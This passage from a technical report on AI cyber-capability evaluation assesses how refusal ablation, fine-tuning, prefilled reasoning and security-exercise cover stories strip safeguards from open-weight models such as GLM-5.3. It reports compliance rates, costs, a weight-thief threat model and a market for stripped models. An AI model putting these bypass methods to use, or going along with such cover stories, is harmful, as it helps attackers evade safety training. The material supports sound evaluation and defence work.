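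Carleo and colleagues checked the answers with three static analysers, which search code for flaws without running it. Two of the researchers then reviewed every answer that at least one analyser flagged. The analysers flagged 473 of the 630 answers from the ablated models, but all three agreed on only 71 of these. The success rates in the table also add up to 473, so the reviewers must have accepted every flagged answer. One analyser alone flagged 125 of them, and it flags suspicious-looking queries whether or not a user controls the text in them. Some of the successes may therefore not be real flaws. On the other hand, the researchers counted every unflagged answer as a failure without reading it.

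This experiment measured ability as well as compliance, but the ability was very different from hacking. The instruction told the model how to create the flaw, by joining user input directly to the query. The model did not have to find a flaw in someone else's program or break into anything. Li and colleagues' repair experiment gives similar evidence about defensive work.

### A skill that was missing

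Ablation did not improve the 3B model's success rate, which fell slightly, by less than the variation between runs. The model had rarely refused before ablation. When it failed, it often copied the safe code and added a comment about the request, or changed the wrong part of the program. Carleo and colleagues conclude that it understood the instruction but could not carry out the edit.

This is probably right, although the first kind of failure could also be an unstated refusal. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which would miss a model that returned the safe code with a polite comment. But changing the wrong part looks like a genuine mistake, and the ablated 3B model was 41 points behind the ablated 7B model on the snippets and 65 points behind on the web applications. All the models also ran in a compressed form that stores each weight in 4 bits, which may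 have hurt the smallest one most.

In Carleo and colleagues' data, the largest model was both the most capable and the most likely to refuse, so willingness and capability were somewhat related, although the paper describes them as independent. Refusals can hide a lot of ability only in a model that is highly capable and often refuses.

### Gains too large for refusals to explain

If removing refusals raises a model's score by more than the refusals could have lowered it, something other than the refusals must also have changed.

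*Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) tested three general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, finding the security-relevant changes in a patch and classifying reported vulnerabilities. It also tested them on 20 ordinary tasks and 10 openly malicious requests. The table shows two scores, each averaged across the three models and ranging from 0 to 1.

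| Change to the model | Security score | Security tasks refused | General score | Malicious requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 17% | 0.74 | 10% |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 11% | 0.76 | 10% |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 11% | 0.75 | 47% |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.51 | 9% | 0.72 | 10% |
| LoRA on harmless examples | 0.50 | 14% | 0.88 | 30% |
| LoRA on security examples | 0.87 | 0% | 0.83 | 13% |

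LoRA training on security examples raised the security score from 0.46 to 0.87 and ended the refusals on those tasks. The original models refused 17% of the security tasks, so even if every refused task had scored 0 and would otherwise have earned a perfect 1, refusals would have lowered the score by only 0.17. At least 0.24 of the 0.41 increase therefore came from something else.

The real share is probably larger. If the models had done as well on the refused tasks as on the others, they would have scored 0.46/0.83, or about 0.55. Refusals would then explain 0.09 points of the increase, and training 0.32.

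The training used 240 security examples in the same style as the test, so some improvement is unsurprising. The scoring program checks what share of a list of required concepts appears in an answer, so the models may have learned to mention those concepts without getting better at security. Isaac and Gervais also ran automatic tests on four code repairs by the 1.5B model. The original passed one, the trained version passed two, and a version with four refusal directions removed also passed two. Four repairs are too few to show whether training improved the model's security skill.

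A version trained specifically to suppress refusals scored 0.87 as well. The result still does not measure hidden ability, because that training also used 240 security examples.

The version trained only on harmless examples comes closer to isolating the effect of removing refusals, since it saw no security material in training. Its security score rose by just 0.04. But it still refused 14% of the security tasks, so its score doesn't measure all of the model's hacking ability either.

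### More answers without more skill

Removing the single refusal direction raised the number of malicious requests the models answered from 3 of 30 (10%) to 14 (47%), but barely changed their security score. Neither result shows how good the models were at hacking, before or after the edit. An answer counted if it wasn't a refusal and described some kind of procedure, whether or not the procedure would work, so the increase shows only that the models complied more often. The security score does measure some ability, but on defensive tasks that the models mostly attempted even before the edit.

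Isaac and Gervais also removed a random direction as a control, which many ablation studies leave out. This reduced refusals on the security tasks from 17% to 11%, just as much as removing the refusal direction did. The difference is about five answers out of 90, so it may well be chance. On the malicious requests, removing a random direction changed nothing, so the jump to 47% seems to come from removing the refusal direction in particular.

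The small average change in the security score also hides large changes that partly cancel. In the main experiment, removing the refusal direction raised the 3B model's score from 0.39 to 0.54. In a pilot with fewer tasks, the same kind of edit lowered that model's score from 0.61 to 0.53, and the two smaller Qwen models also lost 0.10 or more. The 3B model's gain is not a reliable estimate, because the effect reversed when the tasks changed. With models this small and only 30 security tasks, the experiment can't rule out either a moderate gain or a moderate loss.

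### Does the gap widen with model size?

Dombrowski and colleagues studied how much more dangerous models become when someone removes their safeguards, using a much wider range of model sizes, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be hazardous to publish, so they combined two safer measurements.

The first is accuracy on the hacking questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help an attacker. The second is compliance, the share of 516 open-ended questions about cyberattacks that a model answers instead of refusing. They multiply the two and compare the result before and after removing refusals:

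safety gap = (accuracy after × compliance after) − (accuracy before × compliance before)

For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 46% both before and after ablation, while compliance rose from 1% to 98%. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a gap of 0.46 × 0.98 − 0.46 × 0.01, or about 45 percentage points. The other gaps in the table were calculated from the published figures in the same way. All the models except Llama 3.1 405B had their refusals ablated.

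| Model | Accuracy on hacking questions | Attack questions answered | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% → 36% | 3% → 71% | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40% → 40% | 3% → 90% | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% → 46% | 1% → 98% | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% → 58% | 12% → 100% | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (fine-tuned) | 62% → 62% | 5% → 87% | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41% → 41% | 58% → 97% | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 53% | 21% → 100% | 42 |
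| Qwen2.5 32B | 61% → 62% | 21% → 100% | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63% → 64% | 21% → 99% | 50 |

The gap widens with model size in both families, though it seems to level off among the largest models. In the Llama family, this is probably because the method changed. The researchers could not ablate the 405B model, so they fine-tuned it on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and it still refused some questions. When both models are fine-tuned this way, the gap grows from 39 points for the 70B model to 51 points for the 405B model.

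The smallest Qwen model had no meaningful gap. The original already answered 73% of the attack questions, and fine-tuning on harmful requests lowered this to 64%. Ablation failed because the researchers found no direction they could remove to stop refusals without disturbing the model's answers to harmless requests.

Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy on a multiple-choice test designed so that refusals could not affect the score. The researchers counted the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would otherwise have refused. The results are decent evidence that ablation doesn't erase a model's knowledge of hacking. But they can't show whether refusals were hiding any skill, because the test already bypassed refusals in the original model.

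Multiplying the two measurements also has a drawback, because they come from different questions. A model may recognise the right answer among four and still be unable to write an exploit. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones about the same subject.

Guessing also inflates the results for small models. A model that guesses at random gets 25% of four-choice questions right, so if it complied with every request, it would have an apparent dangerous capability of 25%. The usual correction subtracts 25% from the accuracy and divides the result by 75%. This lowers the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 36% to about 15%, and that of the 405B model from 62% to about 49%. The larger model's score is then over three times the smaller one's, instead of less than twice.

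The gap also widened with model size in the tests on planted flaws. Ablation added nothing to the 3B model's success on web applications, but it added 68 points to the 7B model's and 88 to the 14B model's. Size alone doesn't create a gap, however, since GLM-5.2 was willing to attempt CAISI's exploit tasks. Refusals can usually hide more ability in a larger model, but how much they hide depends on the model's safety training and on the test.

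### Loss of ability

A modified model may do worse than the original would have done without refusals. Whether this happens depends partly on the method, and general tests don't always detect it.

Dombrowski and colleagues had another language model grade the models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Ablation barely changed the scores. Llama 3.1 8B went from 93% to 92%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 97% to 98%. Fine-tuning on the 51 harmful requests did much more damage. The 8B model fell to 70% and the 70B model to 84%, though the 405B model lost only five points. Accuracy on the multiple-choice hacking questions fell by at most two points in these models, so that test alone would not have revealed most of the damage.

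Fine-tuning on harmless data can also reduce a model's knowledge of hacking. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 safe answers, many of them explicit refusals of harmful requests. Accuracy on the hacking questions fell from 61% to 53% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 63% to 54% for the 72B version. The same training still made Llama 3.1 8B answer 84% of the attack questions, up from 1%. Using only harmless data helps an evaluator separate the effect of removing refusals from that of adding skill, but it may also reduce the skill the evaluator wants to measure.

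Ablation can also hurt performance. Isaac and Gervais removed the refusal direction from the 1.5B model at several strengths. At normal strength, its security score fell from 0.60 to 0.50, while its refusals on those tasks and its general score did not change. Removing a random direction at the same strength did no harm. The test used few tasks, but it suggests that the refusal direction can overlap with something the model uses for security work. A refusal direction found by comparing security requests with harmless ones might well carry some information about security.

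The results for planted flaws weakly suggest the same problem. The original 7B model attempted 143 of its 150 runs on snippets and succeeded in 141. The ablated version attempted all 150 and succeeded in 134. The variation between runs is large enough to explain the loss, but an edit that removed refusals and changed nothing else should have raised the total slightly.

Carleo and colleagues also kept damaged models out of their results. After each edit, they tested whether the model still refused harmful requests and whether it still wrote coherent text and code. They rejected versions that failed and tried again with other settings. This is a sensible way to estimate what ablation can achieve, because a patient attacker would do the same. Someone who ablates a model once and uses the first result may do worse.

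Young and Yamaguchi et al. found that the losses can be much larger in newer models. Long hacking tasks depend on written reasoning, so evaluators can't assume that good results from older chat models will carry over.

### Changes in how a model decides

An ablated model can keep its knowledge and still make different decisions. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested for this with a task that no model refused. The models played the research director of an investment fund. Each week they read the same analysts' notes and debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, predicted whether its shares would rise or fall, and explained why. The experiment covered 60 companies over 18 weeks and used original and ablated versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B. Each version made five predictions per company each week, or 21,600 in total across the four versions.

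The original models never refused, so any difference between them and the ablated versions was a side effect of the ablation. The ablated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the ablated Qwen did so 7.4 points more often. Fafuła registered this hypothesis before collecting the data, which makes the result more credible.

The ablated Gemma also expressed slightly less confidence in its predictions than the original, while the ablated Qwen expressed considerably more. Both used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions, though Fafuła treats the changes in wording as exploratory. The original Qwen nearly always chose a one-week time horizon, but the ablated version did so only about 55% of the time. The results did not support another preregistered prediction, which concerned very low confidence.

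The ablated models could still follow instructions. Every answer was in the required format, and the ablated Qwen did as well as the original on all the checks. The ablated Gemma was a little less precise: it gave a concrete price or event that would change its answer in 85% of cases, compared with 95% for the original.

None of the models could predict share prices. The ablated Gemma appeared to invest better than the original, but this was because it was more optimistic and the market rose in 12 of the 18 weeks. On large companies, the ablated model's average return was 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and −0.61% in weeks when it fell. The original's average return was close to zero in both.

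Something similar could happen on a hacking test. An agent has to decide whether to pursue an unpromising flaw, whether an exploit has worked, and when to give up. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss sometimes failed because it abandoned a good approach. A more optimistic version might persist and succeed, or it might waste its budget on an approach that doesn't work. If its score rose, part of the increase would come from this greater optimism, even on tasks that the original had never refused. Share predictions are very different from hacking, though, so we shouldn't expect the same 7 to 12 points on a hacking test.

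Differences in software can look like effects of ablation. Fafuła discarded a full set of results for the ablated Gemma because its files included an outdated template that garbled the instructions. In an earlier pilot, the original and ablated models were compressed by different methods, and a clean comparison overturned the pilot's main finding. Evaluators who download an ablated model instead of making their own should check that both versions receive exactly the same text and run in the same form.

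### Ablation of GLM-5.3

Ablation may not work as well on the largest and most capable models, which have usually had more safety training and are more expensive to edit and test. Dombrowski and colleagues did not manage to make a good ablated version of Llama 3.1 405B, but this may have been due to their equipment more than the model. Their eight GPUs could hold it only in compressed form, and their software couldn't edit compressed weights. Hadetskyi and colleagues did ablate the even larger Kimi K2, though about half of its cybercrime refusals remained on one set of requests.

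GLM-5.3 is a more important case, because its hacking ability is close to that of Claude Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises how Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic ablated its refusals. The work took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400. A team that had done this before would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. Ablation reduced the model's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, without worsening its performance on science questions.

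This is expensive compared with the estimate by Arditi and colleagues of less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. The edit is simple arithmetic, so most of the money presumably went on trial and error. That would also explain why an experienced team could do it for about a quarter of the price. It is still cheap for an attacker, at roughly a thousandth of the computing budget OpenAI imagined in its worst-case study.

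Fasano and colleagues also tested how easily an attacker could get GLM-5.3 to attack a critical system in a simulated world. They tried three methods, 50 times each in every variant:

- Telling the model that it was taking part in a security exercise worked 64% of the time.
- Writing the start of its reasoning for it, as if it had already decided to proceed, worked 92% of the time.
- Ablation worked every time.

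The 100% compliance rate doesn't rule out occasional refusals. A model that refuses 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of complying in all of 50 independent attempts (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This partly reflects the researchers' limited access to Claude. Vonk explains that they could try only the cover story, because Anthropic's public interface doesn't let users write the model's reasoning or edit its weights.

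These results all concern compliance, and they are strong evidence that ablation can remove most refusals from a model near the frontier. The science questions are the only reported check on how the edit affected the model's abilities, and they suggest it did little general damage. But a model can keep its general score and get worse at security, as the small Qwen model did, and short questions do not test whether an agent can still carry out a long attack.

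### The exploit scores for GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues also measured how well GLM-5.3 could hack. According to Vonk, the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. On 100 tasks that required taking control of a vulnerable open-source program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero.

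The researchers also tried longer tasks. In one, GLM-5.3 examined a popular browser over a day, with less than an hour of direction from a researcher. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit chain in eight hours of computing, for about $20.

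Vonk doesn't say whether these GLM-5.3 results come from the original or the ablated model. If they come from the ablated model, they show directly that it could still build exploits after losing its refusals. Otherwise, the evidence that this ability survived ablation is indirect and comes mainly from the science questions.

Refusals may not have hidden much of GLM-5.3's exploit-writing ability. NIST, the US standards institute that CAISI belongs to, reports that the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2 allow it to help with exploit development as an agent. If GLM-5.3 is similar, the original model already attempts nearly all of these tasks, so ablation would reveal little extra ability. Ablation would matter mainly for openly malicious requests, such as attacking a named target, which the original does refuse. Running ExploitBench on both versions would then mostly test whether ablation had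 damaged the model's abilities.

Detecting a loss of hacking ability from ablation would take a fairly large test. Suppose the original model builds 50 exploits in 410 attempts and ablation removes a quarter of its ability, so the edited version builds about 38. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 12. To be confident of the loss, the evaluator would need several times as many attempts, or a scoring method that also counts partial progress.

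The two versions would also need the same scoring rules. Vonk notes that CAISI gave GLM-5.3 61.1% on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's 50 successes in 410 attempts is about 12%. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial exploits, while Anthropic counted complete exploits in every attempt. If one laboratory scored the original and another scored an ablated version, the difference in scoring rules could easily be larger than any effect of ablation.

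As Vonk points out, the finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are easy to remove serves Anthropic's interests. But the model's weights are public, so other researchers can ablate its refusals and run the original and ablated versions on the same hacking tasks.

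## How closely the tests match an open-weight user or a weight thief

A model can be far more dangerous when an attacker has its weights. The attacker can then edit them, train the model further and run it where no provider can monitor its use. A customer who uses a closed model through the developer's API, the interface programs use to send requests to the model, faces every safeguard and can change only the prompt. A hacking score is therefore a good guide to what an attacker could do only if the evaluator had access similar to the attacker's and made a similar effort.

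### Four kinds of attacker

| Attacker | Safeguards they face | What they can do about refusals | Hardware they need | Closest evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API user of a closed model | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, account bans | Reword requests, retry, use jailbreaks | An ordinary computer | The public version with every safeguard on, with and without jailbreaks |
| User of an open model that someone else has stripped | Any refusals that survived, plus the host's rules if they rent access | Reword requests, retry, switch to another stripped version | A laptop for a small model or rented access, a GPU server for a large model | The same stripped version in the same compressed form |
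| Skilled team with open weights | Refusal training | Prompting, ablation, fine-tuning | One GPU to several servers, depending on the model and the training | A fine-tuning study like that of Wallace and colleagues |
| Weight thief | Refusal training | Prompting, ablation and fine-tuning, once the model runs | Enough servers to run a frontier model | The final weights with classifiers off, before and after ablation or fine-tuning |

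How much help with cyber misuse an API user gets depends heavily on the provider. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 prompts that asked for such help. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. These rates apply to people who only send prompts. Someone with the open model's weights can probably edit them to push the 44% much higher, an option that customers of the best closed models don't have.

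The hardware depends mostly on the size of the model, because a computer has to hold all the weights in memory:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 7 billion parameters takes 3.5 gigabytes when each parameter is compressed to half a byte, so it fits on a laptop. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and takes about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least eight GPUs to hold the weights. Few people own a machine with eight H200s, but anyone with a credit card can rent one.

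Compressing a model more heavily makes it cheaper to run but may also make it less capable. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter on rented servers with H200 or newer GPUs. It then reproduced the developer's published scores on two science and mathematics tests, to check that neither the compression nor a setup mistake had lowered performance much. A hobbyist who compresses the same model further to fit cheaper hardware may get noticeably less hacking ability from it than CAISI did.

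### What a weight thief gets

A thief who copies a closed model's weights avoids the classifiers, monitoring and account bans, but the copied model still has its refusal training. A test with the classifiers off shows roughly what the thief could do before modifying the model.

An evaluator who tests a model without ablation or fine-tuning assumes that a weight thief won't use them either. That is hard to believe of someone who can steal a frontier model, since an experienced team could ablate GLM-5.3 for about $1,200, according to Vonk.

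A developer can use a helpful-only model to stand in for the thief's modified copy, but the two may differ in skill. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation typically lowered the scores of the reasoning models they studied by 5% to 30% on ordinary tests, so the thief's copy may well be worse. It could also be better if the thief trains it on hacking exercises.

Suppose a closed model with its classifiers off refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 40 of the other 80. The helpful-only version solves 52 of the 100. An ablated copy of the final weights solves 10 of the 20 tasks that the original refused and 37 of the other 80, for a total of 47. A thief who keeps both copies can use the original on the 80 tasks it accepts and the ablated copy on the rest, and so solve 50. The test with classifiers off therefore underestimates the thief by 10 tasks, and the helpful-only test overestimates the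 thief by 2. With other numbers, the helpful-only test could just as easily underestimate the thief.

The developer can ablate or fine-tune a copy of the final weights and run the hacking tests on that, instead of relying on the helpful-only version. Outside evaluators can do the same only if the developer gives them the weights or makes the edits for them.

The match also depends on which weights the thief takes. Developers may hold several versions of a model, some more compliant than the public one. A thief who took a helpful-only version would have no refusals to remove. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable. If OpenAI made it more permissive by changing the weights and not only the filters, a thief who took that version would have fewer refusals to remove.

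Running a stolen model may be harder than running an open one. Developers of open-weight models usually publish files that work with standard software, but a closed model may need the company's own code and possibly a particular hardware setup. A government could probably solve these problems, but they might stop an ordinary criminal for some time.

### Stripped models that anyone can use

People who want an open model without refusals can often download one instead of removing the refusals themselves. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models…* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July, but this count includes models without safeguards that go by other labels, so comparing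 it with the May figure doesn't show how fast the supply grew.

Neither figure measures how good the stripped models are at hacking. Many entries are probably small models, or copies of the same model in different formats. NPR quotes the head of a security company as saying that a laptop costing about $400 can do the stripping, but such a laptop can't hold a model anywhere near the frontier. For estimating the danger, the capability of the best stripped model matters much more than the number of stripped models.

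By that standard, the supply improved a lot in 2026. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a company that rents out stripped open-weight models, including a version of GLM-5.3. Its customers don't need a GPU server or any knowledge of ablation, but they have to send their requests to someone else's computers, which a cautious criminal may not want to do. The service also offers logging and rules for blocking or escalating requests, so customers can still face system-level controls if the host applies them.

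A stripped version of GLM-5.3 was already on sale when Mills was writing on September 4, 2026. The US government's CAISI published its assessment of the model's hacking ability almost two weeks later, on September 17, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Stokel-Walker mentions a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals stripped out, whose supplier claims it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The claim is plausible, since Anthropic's researchers got the rate down to between 2% and 12%. But the figure is the supplier's own, and it doesn't measure whether the model still hacks as well as the original.

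Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that merely doesn't refuse may not count as designed for that, and the platform has left most such models up. In October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had openly advertised for attacks. Removing a model doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

An evaluator who wants to know what unskilled users can do should therefore test the public versions with refusals removed, as well as the developer's original. The public versions vary in quality. Some that Young tested kept almost all of their general ability, while Fafuła had to discard results from one with a faulty template. An unskilled user may not notice such a fault, or may switch to a version that works.

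### How CAISI and AISI set the safeguards

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are a good match for what someone would get by downloading the model and changing nothing. CAISI ran the weights on servers it controlled and sent no requests to Z.ai's API or to other companies that host the model.

Testing GLM-5.3 through Z.ai could have given different results. Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai launched the model, it announced protections that included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is certain to stay with a downloaded copy. This may partly explain why Fasano and colleagues found no meaningful safeguards in the model, while Z.ai advertises several layers of protection.

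CAISI tested the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off. The model-level safeguards stayed on in every model, and CAISI tested no ablated versions. Ordinary customers can't get the closed models in this form. The test conditions are closest to those of a weight thief who hasn't yet altered the model's refusals.

CAISI used different settings for its separate safeguard tests, leaving the closed models' filters on as they are for the public. The document therefore describes two attackers, one who faces the filters and one who doesn't. Opus 4.8 captured 38.1% of the flags on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 captured 40.7%, but a member of the public trying the same tasks would probably do worse because of the filters.

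Any refusals left in the ability tests could also affect CAISI's overall ranking of models. CAISI combines results from many tests with item response theory, a method from exam scoring. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times better odds of solving a task. If the calculation counts refusals as failures, the model looks less skilled than it is. Suppose a model would solve half of a set of equally hard tasks, which is odds of 1 to 1. If it refuses a fifth of the tasks at random, it solves 40%, and its odds fall to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. That lowers its score by 400 × log₁₀(1/0.67), or about 70 points.

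AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models used 70 short tasks at four difficulty levels. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. On "The Last Ones", a longer cyber range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a gap of almost seven months. In 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

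Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI retried, as any user could. AISI doesn't mention whether the closed models in the comparison had their filters on. If some of them refused tasks, the real gap in skill would be wider than the gap AISI measured.

AISI thinks its setup probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. "Slightly" is a judgement, since AISI didn't run a comparison test in which it tried harder. That judgement is easy to accept for refusals, because so few remained, but less so for an attacker who fine-tunes the model or builds better software around it, since nobody knows how much those changes would add to GLM-5.2's abilities.

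One check suggests that the comparison between models is robust. When AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 20 times as many tokens (50 million per task), the open models still matched the same closed models. A larger budget may raise all the scores, but it didn't change how far behind the open models were.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The UK AISI / CAISI *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same approach for the closed US models, with system-level safeguards off. Kimi K3 is a model from Moonshot AI, which also made Kimi K2. The model's hosting limited which tests the two institutes could run. They published their results on July 23, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights.

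K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Its scores should therefore mostly reflect skill:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not given as an average |
| Flaws exploited to run arbitrary code | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on "The Last Ones" (out of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

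Refusals can't easily explain K3's failure to run arbitrary code on any of the 41 tasks. It tried to develop exploits and often got partway, so it probably lacked the skill for the last and hardest stage. Ablation is unlikely to help with that, although training might.

GLM-5.2's 24% here is slightly higher than the 21.4% that CAISI published two weeks earlier on the same benchmark. Evidently, chance or small differences in setup can move a score by two or three points. An evaluator who ablated a model and saw its score rise by that much would have no good reason to attribute the gain to the ablation.

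### When leaving out ablation matters

If an open model attempts nearly every task, testing it with or without ablation gives almost the same result. This seems to be true of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and, after a few retries, DeepSeek V4-Pro on the institutes' tests. Ablating these models could even make the estimate less accurate by reducing their skill.

Ablation could matter more for the closed models. CAISI doesn't report how many tasks Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused in the ability tests with their filters off, so outsiders can't tell how much a thief would gain by ablating one of them. Counting the refusals in the existing transcripts would take far less work than ablating the models, and if there were almost none, there would be little need for ablation.

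ExploitBench's neutral wording is realistic for the exploit-writing part of an attack. The benchmark presents a flaw and asks for an exploit, and GLM-5.2 accepts this although it refuses most openly malicious requests. An attacker who wants a browser exploit can copy that wording, because they don't need to tell the model what the exploit is for.

Other parts are harder to disguise. A ransom note, or a command that shuts down a hospital's backups, looks malicious however the request is worded. An agent that works inside a victim's network for hours will also see whose network it is. In Anthropic's simulated attacks on a critical system, ablation made GLM-5.3 comply more reliably than telling it that it was in a security exercise. A test made up only of neutral exploit tasks would not show this difference.

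Evaluators should therefore decide separately for each test whether to ablate refusals. Ablation adds little to a benchmark that the model already attempts in full. It is probably worth the money for simulated attacks with realistic victims, and for any open model whose developer has trained it to refuse exploit work as well.

### What a small computing budget can add

Attackers who have the weights can also do a lot besides removing refusals. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with 8 hours on one H100 GPU, which costs less than $36. Their attacker gets no help from human experts, the web or a stronger model, so the agent has to improve through practice alone, using its ability to tell when it has found the right hidden string.

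They used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. They set aside 54 tasks for practice and 36 for the final test. The agent could take up to 20 steps per attempt, and on average it solved 58% of the test tasks on a single try. Wei and colleagues then tried five ways to improve it:

- letting it attempt each task several times
- letting it take more steps before giving up
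- having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign the procedure that the agent follows

The best of these raised the agent's success rate within the budget by more than 40% in relative terms, from 58% to at least 81%. Rewriting the instructions after each failure worked best. It did better than trying again with the same instructions, and it takes only one extra request to the model per attempt.

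Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only 33 successful attempts at the practice tasks, and it did better on the test tasks as well. When the agent had many tries, five passes through the data worked better than ten, because longer training made its attempts too similar. Redesigning the procedure also helped, but the results varied a lot between versions.

The headline figure compares a single try with several, so part of the gain comes from having more chances. Wei and colleagues estimate the effect of repeated tries by running each task *n* times, counting the *c* successes, and calculating the chance that a random selection of *k* runs includes at least one success:

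pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If the agent solves a task in 3 of 12 runs, its chance of solving it in one try is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. Its chance of solving it at least once in five tries is 1 − 126/792, or about 84%. The agent's skill is the same in both cases, but an attacker who can keep trying will usually succeed.

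On a live network, failed logins may lock an account or alert a defender, so a second try doesn't start from the same position. Wei and colleagues therefore assume the attacker gets only one try at such a target. The attacker then has to improve the agent beforehand, by fine-tuning it or redesigning its procedure, which takes more computing and gains less than repeated tries would.

This probably doesn't mean that the institutes' scores are 40% too low. Some tests already allow several tries, which would remove part of the gain that Wei and colleagues found. OpenAI, for example, counted a challenge as solved if gpt-oss succeeded in at least one of 12 tries. Wei and colleagues also tested a much weaker model than today's, on easy tasks. A model that already solves 90% of a test can't improve by 40%. On the hardest tasks, where the model never succeeds, it has no successes of its own to learn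 from.

Still, their main recommendation is sensible. Evaluators should increase the number of tries and steps until the score stops rising, and publish the results that show it has stopped. AISI's results include some evidence that the score had stopped rising, since GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of "The Last Ones", well within its limit of 100 million tokens. More tokens alone would probably not have taken it much further, but better instructions or some training might have.

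### Where attackers would do more than evaluators

Evaluators usually give each model the same number of tokens, but attackers budget in money. Equal token limits make cheap open models look weaker than they would with equal spending. A full run of "The Last Ones" cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimates that a run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' prices, so an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

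Many criminals also don't care which company they break into. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs, which is a poor chance for an attacker who needs to get into one particular network. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten different networks, each as weak as this one, would have about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An alarm on one network wouldn't alert the others, so this attacker would avoid the limit on repeated tries. The 10% rate is very uncertain, because one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to above 40%.

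The institutes also do little to adapt their tools to each model. CAISI used a general-purpose agent that comes with its testing software, and limited each ExploitBench task to 300 messages. A skilled team could spend months building an agent around one open model, train the model to hack, and have an experienced hacker step in whenever it got stuck. OpenAI's worst-case study included such training, but only for its own model and with 2025 methods.

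### Where evaluators do more than attackers could

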